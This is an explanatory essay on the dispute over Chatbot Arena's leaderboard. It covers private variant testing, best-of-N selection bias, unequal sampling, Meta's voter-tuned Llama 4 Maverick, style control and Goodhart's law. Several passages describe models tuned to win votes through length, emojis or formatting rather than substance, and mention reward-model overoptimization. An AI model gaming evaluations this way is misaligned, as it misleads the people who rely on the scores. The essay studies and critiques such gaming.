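# What the "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute means for measuring AI progress

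## What did the paper accuse Chatbot Arena of, and how well do the charges stand up?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. LMSYS, a group of researchers from UC Berkeley and several other universities, launched it in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, as is the company that runs it. By spring 2025 visitors had cast about three million votes, and the site's leaderboard had become the standard place to compare a new model with its rivals.

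*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's ranking favoured a few large companies and that those companies could raise their own scores. The Arena's operators published a point-by-point reply that disputed most of the factual claims and promised some changes. Much of the dispute is statistical, so it helps to know first how votes become scores.

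### From votes to scores

A visitor to the Arena types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a battle. The operators' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes the pairing as anonymous and randomized, and from the first week the Arena counted only votes cast while the names were hidden.

The Arena ranks models using Bradley-Terry, a statistical model from 1952, because ranking them by percentage of wins would favor those that mostly met weak opponents. Bradley-Terry gives each competitor a single strength and uses the difference between two strengths to explain each result. If model i has strength β_i and model j has strength β_j, then i wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the Arena converts them to a scale like the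 one used in chess. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that leads another by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 11 points means about 52 wins in 100 battles, and a lead of 100 points means about 64.

The method's most important assumption here is unbiased sampling, which means that the votes behind a model's score are a representative sample of the votes it would get in general. Someone who publishes only the highest of several scores violates this assumption, even if every vote was honest.

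### The authors' own stake

Singh and most of her co-authors work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, or for its research arm, Cohere Labs. One co-author is at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models there, and the rest are at universities. "The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that some of the team had submitted Cohere models to the Arena, and says the study grew out of a complaint that one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in too few battles. The team asked the operators about this in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that followed that some providers were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once. The affiliations and the complaint are good reasons to check the paper's numbers against the Arena's, which is possible for most of them.

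### Private testing

"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses data on about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, with leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. Its evidence for the most serious charge comes from a far smaller set, because the battle records that the Arena releases leave out private variants, which are unreleased versions of models that run under an anonymous label. The paper instead relied on a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models in them who they were.

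They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Amazon had 7, while xAI and the startup Reka had one each. On a separate leaderboard for models that read images, they found another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. Asking a model who made it is not a fully reliable way to identify it. Several models that answered "ChatGPT" seem to have belonged to the Arena's own research project, and the researchers reassigned them by hand. But the Arena did not contest the count for Meta in its reply.

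What the Arena contested was the description of all this as an "unstated policy" that favoured big companies. It answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It added that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. (The authors say that Cohere had never tested privately before that year, and that its variants were part of their experiments.)

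LMSYS (2024) did publish such rules on that date. A provider could enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label, leave it there until its rating settled or withdraw it sooner, and receive the result privately. A careful reader could have inferred that some weak results would never be published. It was much harder to guess that a provider might test 27 versions at once and release the favourite. The Arena partly conceded this by promising that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard from March 2024, found out about parallel testing by asking. The charge of an undisclosed policy therefore holds up for parallel testing, but not for private testing itself.

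Favouritism is harder to establish. "The Leaderboard Illusion" infers it from uneven use and cites no provider that asked for tests and was refused. According to The Decoder, the Arena says it tries to meet all requests within its capacity, though that does little for a provider that doesn't know it can ask.

### Unequal sampling

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. For each provider, Singh and colleagues report the highest rate any of its models reached on any day: 34% for Google and for OpenAI, 22% for xAI, and about 3% for Reka and the Allen Institute. This measure exaggerates the gap. OpenAI's 34% comes from 34 appearances in 100 scraped battles on one day in February 2025, for a model whose label is dated the day before. A maximum taken over many models and days will also be high for any provider with many models, a bias the paper warns about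 elsewhere. Still, a tenfold difference is too large for these problems to fully explain.

The Arena does not try to show all models equally often. It says that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. Its policy also gives new models extra battles. The authors reply that the operators' 2024 paper proposed a different rule, which would pick the pairs of models where one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most, and that they have seen no sign of that rule in use. Appearing more often does not in itself raise a model's score, but it narrows the margin of error and sends the provider more of the public's questions.

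### Unequal access to data

Arena prompts are useful to model providers, but some providers get more of them than others. A provider that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt that Arena visitors send to the model, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request a fifth of the data from its battles. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates from battle counts that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Providers also get more data by testing more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The paper also reports that training a model on Arena data produced a large gain on a related test set, but Arena rejects this result because the test used no human votes.

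The dispute over how much data open models received is largely about a definition. "The Leaderboard Illusion" states that open-source models account for 8.8% of the data, and the Arena objected that the share of open models is 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only the 41 models that the paper classes as fully open-source. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama account for another 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.5%, close to the Arena's figure. Open models made up about half of the entries, so by the paper's estimates the average proprietary model received around 1.7 times as much data as the average open one. That imbalance is real, but much milder than 8.8% suggests to anyone who misses the definition.

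### Silent removals

The Arena's public code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and called them "silently deprecated". The 205 probably include many of the 47, since openly retired models would also have few battles. Even if they include all 47, the other 158 had nearly stopped appearing without public notice. The Arena did not mention this charge in its list of factual errors, and in its reply it promised to mark retired models clearly.

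"The Leaderboard Illusion" also says that removals fell more heavily on open models. The difference is modest, with 80% of proprietary models removed, compared with 88 or 89% of open ones.

It is less certain that the removals distort scores. The Bradley-Terry model can rank two models that never faced each other, provided a chain of common opponents links them and the kind of contest stays the same. On the Arena, the mix of languages and topics shifts over the months, while a retired model's old results stay in the calculation. "The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated four models and two kinds of task, and found that withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final order. But that model was built to lose 90% of its battles against one rival on the first task and win 80% on the second. Another simulation showed that the ranking goes wrong when too few pairs of models meet. These simulations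 show how the rankings could go wrong, but they don't measure how inaccurate real Arena scores are.

### Why the best of several scores runs high

Most of the technical argument concerns best-of-N selection: a provider tests N variants and releases only the one with the highest score.

Two identical copies of a model each get a score equal to their true strength plus some luck, which depends on who votes and on which questions. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average is right in expectation and the gap is almost never zero, so the expected higher score is above the true strength. The paper gives a short proof for any number of scores, N. If F(x) is the probability that one score is at or below x, the probability that all N are is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the highest score is shifted upward.

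The size of the shift depends on the margin of error. With 3,000 votes, mostly in close matches, one standard error is about 6 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores is on average 2 standard errors above the mean. A provider that tested 27 identical copies and kept the best would therefore gain about 12 points from luck alone.

Real variants differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Together with the 6-point standard deviation from luck, this gives the measured scores a standard deviation of √(20² + 6²), or about 21 points, and the winner now leads the average variant by about 42 points. Most of that lead is real, because selection now mostly favors variants that voters prefer. Luck accounts for 36/436 of the variance and the same fraction of the lead, or about 3 points.

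| Variants tested | Gain from luck alone, identical copies | Winner's lead if true scores spread by 20 points | Part of that lead due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 12 | 42 | 3 |
| 50 | 13 | 47 | 4 |

The points a winner gained by luck shrink after its release, but the nearly 40 points of real preference in the example do not. The public model keeps collecting votes, and these had no influence on its selection. If the Arena pools old votes with new ones, a lucky 12 points from 3,000 test votes shrinks to 6 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000. The bias is therefore largest on launch day, when the announcement goes out.

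### Eleven points or a hundred

This explains why the two sides published such different numbers. The Arena put the effect of pre-release testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that started from real Arena data. The simulated submissions were identical, so the simulation measures only the effect of luck.

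The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew variants' true scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and kept the highest, repeating this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. The paper first reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The May 2025 revision changed this to about 50 points from twenty, but a summary box still gives the older figures. Neither gain appears in the paper's abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 conference or in the slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for it. The Arena correctly objected that the result depends entirely on the standard deviation chosen for the curve. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from twenty requires about 27.

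The revised "Leaderboard Illusion" also responds in an appendix, which separates luck from real differences between variants. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, adds 17.7 points to the score, or about 56 if the variants' true scores spread by 20 points. Both figures use an approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors, that is too high for 50 variants. The exact average for a bell curve lowers them to about 14 and 47. The Arena and its critics therefore differ by only a few points on how much luck adds.

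The remaining disagreement is over whether the larger part counts as distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7* treats it as a service, because benchmarks exist partly to help providers find their best model. Singh and colleagues answer with a simulated case in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family had several tries.

The Arena has the stronger argument when people use its scores to choose a chatbot. If voters really prefer the released variant by 40 points, the score is correct, provided the public gets the same version that was ranked. "The Leaderboard Illusion" says the Arena did not guarantee this. The score is misleading as a comparison between companies, because one provider had 27 chances to match the voters' taste while another had one, and the leaderboard didn't show how many chances each had.

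### The live test

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test of selection on the real site. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052 (1054 according to the Arena), with four other models in between. The Arena complained that the paper had left out the margins of error, which were ±27 points for one copy and about ±20 for the other. The two scores are about one standard error apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

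That refutes any suggestion that the Arena scored the copies inconsistently, but it does little to answer the argument about selection. Identical copies can differ only by chance, and a provider that keeps the better result benefits from that chance. With margins this wide, two identical copies would score about 14 points apart on average. The Arena's official ranks reduce the effect because they count only the rivals that are better by more than the margin of error, so models with close scores often share a rank. Readers who compare the scores directly don't get that correction.

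The second trial used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists on Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about once in 36 tries. This result is the best public evidence that candidates a company regards as near equals can differ by tens of points in Arena score. A single pair cannot show whether the usual spread is nearer 10 points or 30. The scores of Meta's 27 variants would largely settle that, but the Arena shares such results only with the provider.

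## Does a high rank show a more capable model?

A variant that voters prefer by 40 points may be no better than the provider's other variants at programming, mathematics or getting facts right. Many readers of the leaderboard use the Arena score to judge which model is more capable. This works while voters prefer the more capable models, but providers' efforts to raise the score can make a model more popular without making it more capable.

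### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the Arena provides an example of each.

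Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus some noise. Picking the highest measurements then also selects for luck, as when a provider releases the best-scoring of many variants. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but anyone who knows the size of the noise can adjust for it.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes a measure outside the range where it worked. Visitors in 2023 could easily see that GPT-4 gave better answers than GPT-3.5, but they may be unable to rank two models that both know more than they do.

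Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper about training models against an imperfect imitation of human judgement, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality. But if a provider trains its model just to write more, the answers get longer without becoming more informative.

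Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a different goal. Leaderboard readers want to find good models, while a provider wants a high rank on launch day and may tune a model for the voters. These effects often occur together, since a provider that wants a high rank can adjust the length of its model's answers.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released on the first weekend of April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reported the rank in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, but had to add a correction because Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download.

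Meta explained that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the name. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the public release.

On 8 April the Arena published more than 2,000 battles for public review. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena promised to update its policies and added the downloadable version to the site. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that most of the models ahead of it had been out for some time.

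Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said on a podcast, as quoted by Willison, that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick to be "way at the top". He said the released model had no such tuning. The two versions ended up thirty places apart, far more than luck in the voting could explain. This gap shows how much a rank can depend on tuning for voters, though it doesn't prove that the tuned version was worse at anything else.

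### Training on Arena data

A provider can also tune for the Arena less openly, by training its ordinary models on Arena conversations. To test how much this might help, Singh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere and fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) in three separate runs. Each run used about 166,000 examples, and only the share from Arena battles differed. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

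They then gave the three models the 500 English prompts of ArenaHard, a static benchmark that the Arena's team built from difficult questions its visitors had asked. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
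| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If voters judged as GPT-4o did, the whole improvement would be worth about 200 points on the Arena's scale, with about 150 of them coming from the first 30%. Arena objects to the lack of human votes, the fixed set of prompts, and the use of a language model as judge. The researchers used ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's own.

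That is a good reason to expect some gain on the Arena, but a poor basis for estimating its size. The correlation describes how existing models compare, and Goodhart's law predicts that it may weaken for a model trained on Arena data.

Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak test of this because it mostly measures knowledge. A model can become much better at answering open-ended questions without knowing more facts. Open-ended questions from a source other than the Arena would have tested the claim more directly.

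### What voters can judge

Experienced users doubted the rankings before the paper appeared. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model led the leaderboard by a wide margin but seemed worse when he used it. According to The Decoder, he found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday work, although it ranked much lower, and he saw small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. Willison (2025) describes a similar experience in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, ranked 20th.

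Both men are programmers, and the Arena's votes on programming differ considerably from its general ranking. In December 2024 the Arena opened a leaderboard for web development, where visitors compare two working pages instead of two texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 196 points, enough to win about three battles in four against the second-place model, Gemini-Exp-1206. Earlier that month, Gemini-Exp-1206 had been first in the general ranking, as Willison recorded at the time. Some of the mismatch that programmers noticed therefore probably came from the mix of questions, not from careless voting.

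In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that once models pass roughly the level of GPT-4, voters can't reliably judge the content of their answers, so length and friendliness count for too much. He asked the Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and received two detailed answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different motives. He couldn't tell which was better. A voter may never find out which answer was right, whereas someone who uses a model to repair a program soon finds out whether the repair works.

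Goedecke's evidence is his own experience, but some research supports his view. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved the verdicts of language models used as judges, but made no significant difference with crowd workers, which suggests that many of them had missed the errors. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that models can exploit a bias towards lists, bold text, links and emojis to climb the Arena's ranking.

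Surge AI makes a much stronger claim, that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked. One voter preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch pan, which has nearly twice the area. Surge sells competing evaluation services, and it doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them. The figure is also suspiciously high. If every vote is a choice between two answers, random voting would produce only about 50% disagreement, and random votes could hardly have ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5. The Arena's founders reported in 2024 that crowd votes agreed well with those of experts, although the models they tested were weaker.

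Voters can also be dishonest. Researchers have shown that injected votes can move such rankings, and Arena added a filter in September 2025 against users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Correcting for style

The Arena's operators were working on the influence of style well before the Maverick affair. Users had asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so well and why Claude ranked so low. In response, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a new statistical adjustment called style control.

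Arena's style adjustment adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that model i beats model j becomes 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i − γx)), where β is a model's strength, x is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. The first version had four such terms, for length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The software can separate style from strength because the same model writes the longer answer in some battles and the shorter one in others. Goedecke reports that Anthropic's models rose with the adjustment, while OpenAI's and xAI's fell.

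Style control adjusts only for the features it counts. With it switched on, the tuned Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The tuned model was known for its emojis, which the four terms don't count. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added terms for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

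The adjustment can also remove too much. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), who developed the version for emojis and tone, warn that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Similarly, a model that writes longer answers because it explains more may lose credit it earned. The list of biases is also incomplete. In May 2026 the Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena now corrects for both.

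Some people disagree with removing the effect of style from the scores. A Manning textbook on training models from human feedback attributes the high Arena scores of Meta's earlier Llama 3 models to a more fun personality, which it considers of real value to users. The Arena defends testing before release on similar grounds, and calls it "a positive thing" if models come to suit the preferences of millions of people. That defence is less convincing when voters can't tell that the answer they prefer is wrong, as with the person who asked about cake pans.

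### New questions and harder ones

The Arena's main advantage over a static benchmark is that its visitors keep bringing new questions, so there is no answer key for providers to train on. In 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near-duplicates. They treat this as a serious weakness, but about nine-tenths of the prompts did not return. A provider would gain little by memorising old questions and more by learning what kinds of questions visitors ask.

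Those questions are an unusual sample. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded many tasks with long documents.

In November 2025 the Arena launched an Expert leaderboard, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth of reasoning and specificity. A month later LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the expert and general rankings of 139 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 had almost the same general scores, 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts they scored 1545 and 1440, which means Claude would win about 65% of battles between them. The general ranking didn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to demanding users.

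The Expert leaderboard still counts preferences, and it identifies expertise from the prompt rather than the voter's qualifications, so a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, someone who can write a detailed specialist question is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The results don't support every complaint about the general ranking. Karpathy thought the Arena underrated the Claude 3.5 models, but they did slightly worse on expert prompts than on general ones.

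### Static benchmarks have the same problem

A test with known answers doesn't depend on voters' taste, but providers can game it too. Ehud Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, takes his main example from SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI promoted a revised version called SWE-bench Verified, and Reiter suspects that it chose revisions that suited its own models. He has firmer evidence for OpenAI's o1 model, for which a researcher who ran the test himself got much lower scores than the company had reported. Reiter still considers the Arena one of the best leaderboards available.

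SWE-bench Verified later ran into worse trouble. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. It covered 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. (The 59.4% applies to problems selected because a model had failed them, so the share in the whole test may be much lower.)

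A model that improves on both human votes and automatically scored benchmarks is more likely to have become more capable than one that improves on only one of them, because leaked answers do little to win votes and emojis don't help a program pass its tests.

### Ranking models by paid use

Karpathy suggested looking at what people pay for. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between models from different companies, ranks models by how much text they process. Its customers have real work to do and often run private tests. A bad choice costs them money, so their decisions should reflect both capability and cost. Karpathy thought the idea had great potential to become "very difficult to game", but said OpenRouter did not yet have enough users or variety among them.

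In April 2025 the ranking matched the programmers' impressions better than the Arena did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20th on the Arena, was first, with 1.21 trillion tokens in a month (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). But price visibly affected the ranking too. GPT-4o-mini, the inexpensive model whose Arena rank had puzzled users the year before, was third, and a free version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was fifth.

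Willison also points out that a single large customer could reorder the list by switching models. Counting tokens favours models that write at length, and it misses companies that buy directly from a provider. A provider could also manipulate the ranking by giving its model away for a month, or by buying its own tokens and getting most of the money back. Usage is good evidence of which models a group of developers finds worth the price, which is not the same as what a model can do at its best.

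The Arena has since adopted part of the idea. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, covers longer tasks and counts what users do as well as how they vote, such as whether they download the resulting files, try again or show disapproval. These signals have measurement problems too. The steerability signal originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake straight after the user corrected it. Making more mistakes therefore gave a model more chances to pass, and a model that made none earned no credit. In September 2026 the Arena changed the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time.

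## What disclosure was demanded, and what has the Arena changed?

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to change how it decides which models to show and which to remove. Before the paper came out, they sent the operators five recommendations, which they called urgent and easy to carry out. The Arena's current rules are in its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026.

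| Recommendation | Fault it would cure | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retraction | Providers reveal only their best result | Not adopted: scores of unreleased variants go only to the provider |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at once | A few providers get far more chances and more data | Not adopted: any number, if the Arena has capacity |
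| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and fully open-source models | Open models lose exposure and data | Not adopted: no rule about licences |
| Pick the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most | Large companies' models appear more often | Partly: usually equal chances, with extra exposure for new and leading models |
| List every removal | Models disappear without notice | Adopted: a public list of retired models |

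The limit on variants would do little on its own, because it applies only to variants on the site at the same time. A provider could test three, withdraw them and submit three more, and after nine rounds it would have tried 27. If variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 leads the average by about 42 points, compared with about 18 for the best of three. Singh and colleagues seem aware of this problem, because they say any private testing should come with disclosure of all the scores.

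"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests retiring the lowest-scoring 30% of each licence group. If one group is weaker overall, the Arena would have to retire some models that are better than ones it keeps, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. Uneven removal was also the mildest of the faults, because the gap in removal rates was small.

### A footnote for the model in first place

Willison asked for a simpler disclosure, a footnote on any first-place model that leads to an account of how the provider tested it, including the number of variants and the scores of those it didn't release. His example was a provider that tests 21 models over two months and then picks the best one.

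Readers would need only the number of variants tested to estimate how much luck could have helped. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the best of 21 identical copies scores about 11 points too high on average. Luck could therefore explain a launch-day lead of 5 points over a rival that tested one model, but a lead of 40 points would be far too large.

The other scores would be more informative. The scores of 21 identical copies would typically span about 23 points from best to worst. If a provider's real variants span no more than that, voters like all of them about equally, and the provider gained little by choosing among them. If they span 100 points, most of the differences are real and the choice mattered a lot. Willison wanted to be able to distinguish a provider that was mainly gaming the benchmark from one whose whole family of models scores well.

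A wide span would not prove gaming, since the variants might include small models or early versions that the provider never planned to release. A count of one could also mislead, because any provider can do most of its selection before it submits anything. Cohere, for example, used internal evaluations to choose the finalists for its own Arena test. Even so, readers would know much more than they do now.

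### The preliminary label

In its reply to the paper, Arena also promised to label some new scores "provisional". It has kept this and its other promises, but it changed the label before introducing it.

The original plan would have labelled a model only if its provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, and the label would have stayed until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The label Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 uses the word "preliminary" and applies to every model tested anonymously before release. It stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't specify how many.

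The new rule covers more models, but readers learn less about each one. Under the original plan, the label would have shown which models came from a batch of more than ten. Now a model that was its provider's only entry gets the same label as one chosen from 27.

The Arena uses the label to warn readers that luck may have raised a model's score, but the label doesn't correct the score. The Arena doesn't state in its policy that it discards the model's old votes when it removes the label. If it keeps them, part of any lucky gain stays in the score. Discarding them would remove that gain completely, and the Arena can do this. In July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason in the changelog.

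### Is the ranked model the released one?

The strictest new rules address the problem with Llama 4 Maverick, whose ranked version was not the one people could download. A provider can now get a model onto the leaderboard shortly before its general release, but only if visitors can already use it on the Arena's site. The provider must publicly announce that the release will follow within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and give the Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, the Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it has tested the released version.

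These rules would have required the Arena to remove Meta's customised Maverick. However, the policy requires written confirmation only for this early route. When a provider tests a model privately and then launches it in the usual way, readers have to rely on the new votes cast after the launch.

### Removals and sampling

The list of retired models addresses the complaint about silent removals, at least for models that the Arena officially retires. The policy gives three examples of reasons a model may be retired: it is no longer available, its provider has a newer version, or several providers offer cheaper and better models. The policy doesn't commit the Arena to telling the provider. A model could also stay officially active but almost never appear in battles, and Singh and colleagues identified most of their 205 cases by looking for models that rarely appeared.

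The operators had already promised in December 2024 to sample all models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues think their questions partly prompted this change. Under the 2026 policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", but new and leading models still get extra exposure, so the largest companies will probably continue to get more battles.

The Arena says this doesn't affect the scores. Since July 2025 it has given each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often battles of that kind occur. Suppose model A has met model B 900 times and model C only 100 times. Without weights, A's score would depend mostly on its results against B. With them, each battle against C counts nine times as much as one against B, so the two opponents matter equally. The weighting also widens the margin of error, because 100 votes now carry as much weight as 900, so the Arena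 told its users to expect more ties.

The policy says that with this reweighting the scores "remain unbiased" however the Arena sets the sampling rates. That claim is reasonable when models have fought uneven numbers of battles, provided every important pair has met at least sometimes. But reweighting can't correct for a provider that released the best of many variants, and it doesn't change which providers receive visitors' questions. The original rules, in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered providers data from their own models' battles on request. The current policy makes sharing conversations a normal part of private testing. Providers that test more variants still get more data, so the gap in access that the paper described could easily persist.

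The changelog's entries up to 26 October 2026 record no later move towards the two main demands, which were a limit on variants and scores for withdrawn variants.

### Does private testing require secret scores?

Private testing has valid uses, as Singh and colleagues agree. A provider can learn how the public reacts to a model without announcing it. Anonymity also makes the votes fairer, since people may judge an answer differently if they know which company's model wrote it. Many visitors also enjoy trying models early. In August 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ran on the site under the codename "nano-banana" and attracted so many people that the Arena had to filter misplaced image requests out of another leaderboard's data.

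Testing unreleased models is also a large part of what the Arena does. By April 2025, it had counted more than 300 such tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

None of these benefits depends on keeping the scores secret after launch, because by then the provider has had its feedback, visitors have had their preview, and the model's name is public. The Arena could publish the other variants' scores under their codenames on launch day. It is already stricter with public models. Once a test has begun, the provider can't stop it, and the Arena publishes the result whatever it is.

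In its first response to the paper, as Willison quotes it, the Arena said it publishes only the released model's score to stop providers from advertising the highest score they got in testing. That is a good reason to keep unreleased variants out of the ranking, and scores for models nobody can use wouldn't help anyone choose a chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a footnote. Willison was disappointed because the Arena didn't address his main concern, the quiet withdrawal of every variant but the winner.

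A better argument for secrecy is that disclosure could discourage testing. Rivals might learn from a provider's failed experiments, and a provider that expects bad publicity may submit only safe candidates or test elsewhere. The Arena would then have less to offer its visitors, and providers would still choose among their variants in private. This might justify withholding individual scores, but it is a weak reason to withhold the number of variants, which reveals almost nothing about how a provider builds its models.

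### Selling tests to the companies it ranks

The Arena now also has a financial interest in how much its customers test. When LMArena announced in spring 2025 that it would become a company, it said that it hadn't "fully worked out the business model" but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation to speed up their work. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives customers detailed results from the Arena's voters, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

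The business grew quickly. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In June its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million. It had been about $30 million in January. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

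The Arena's customers include the companies whose models it ranks. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that even the appearance of commercial influence could damage public trust in the leaderboard, and the Arena's business depends on that trust.

According to Sacra, customers pay for the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so the Arena earns more when they test more. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive acknowledges this income is not recurring, so it could fall quickly if the labs cut back. A strict limit on private variants could therefore cost the Arena money. That risk can't be why the Arena originally rejected a limit, because it defended unlimited testing in April 2025, months before it had a paid service. But the risk would make changing its position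 harder now.

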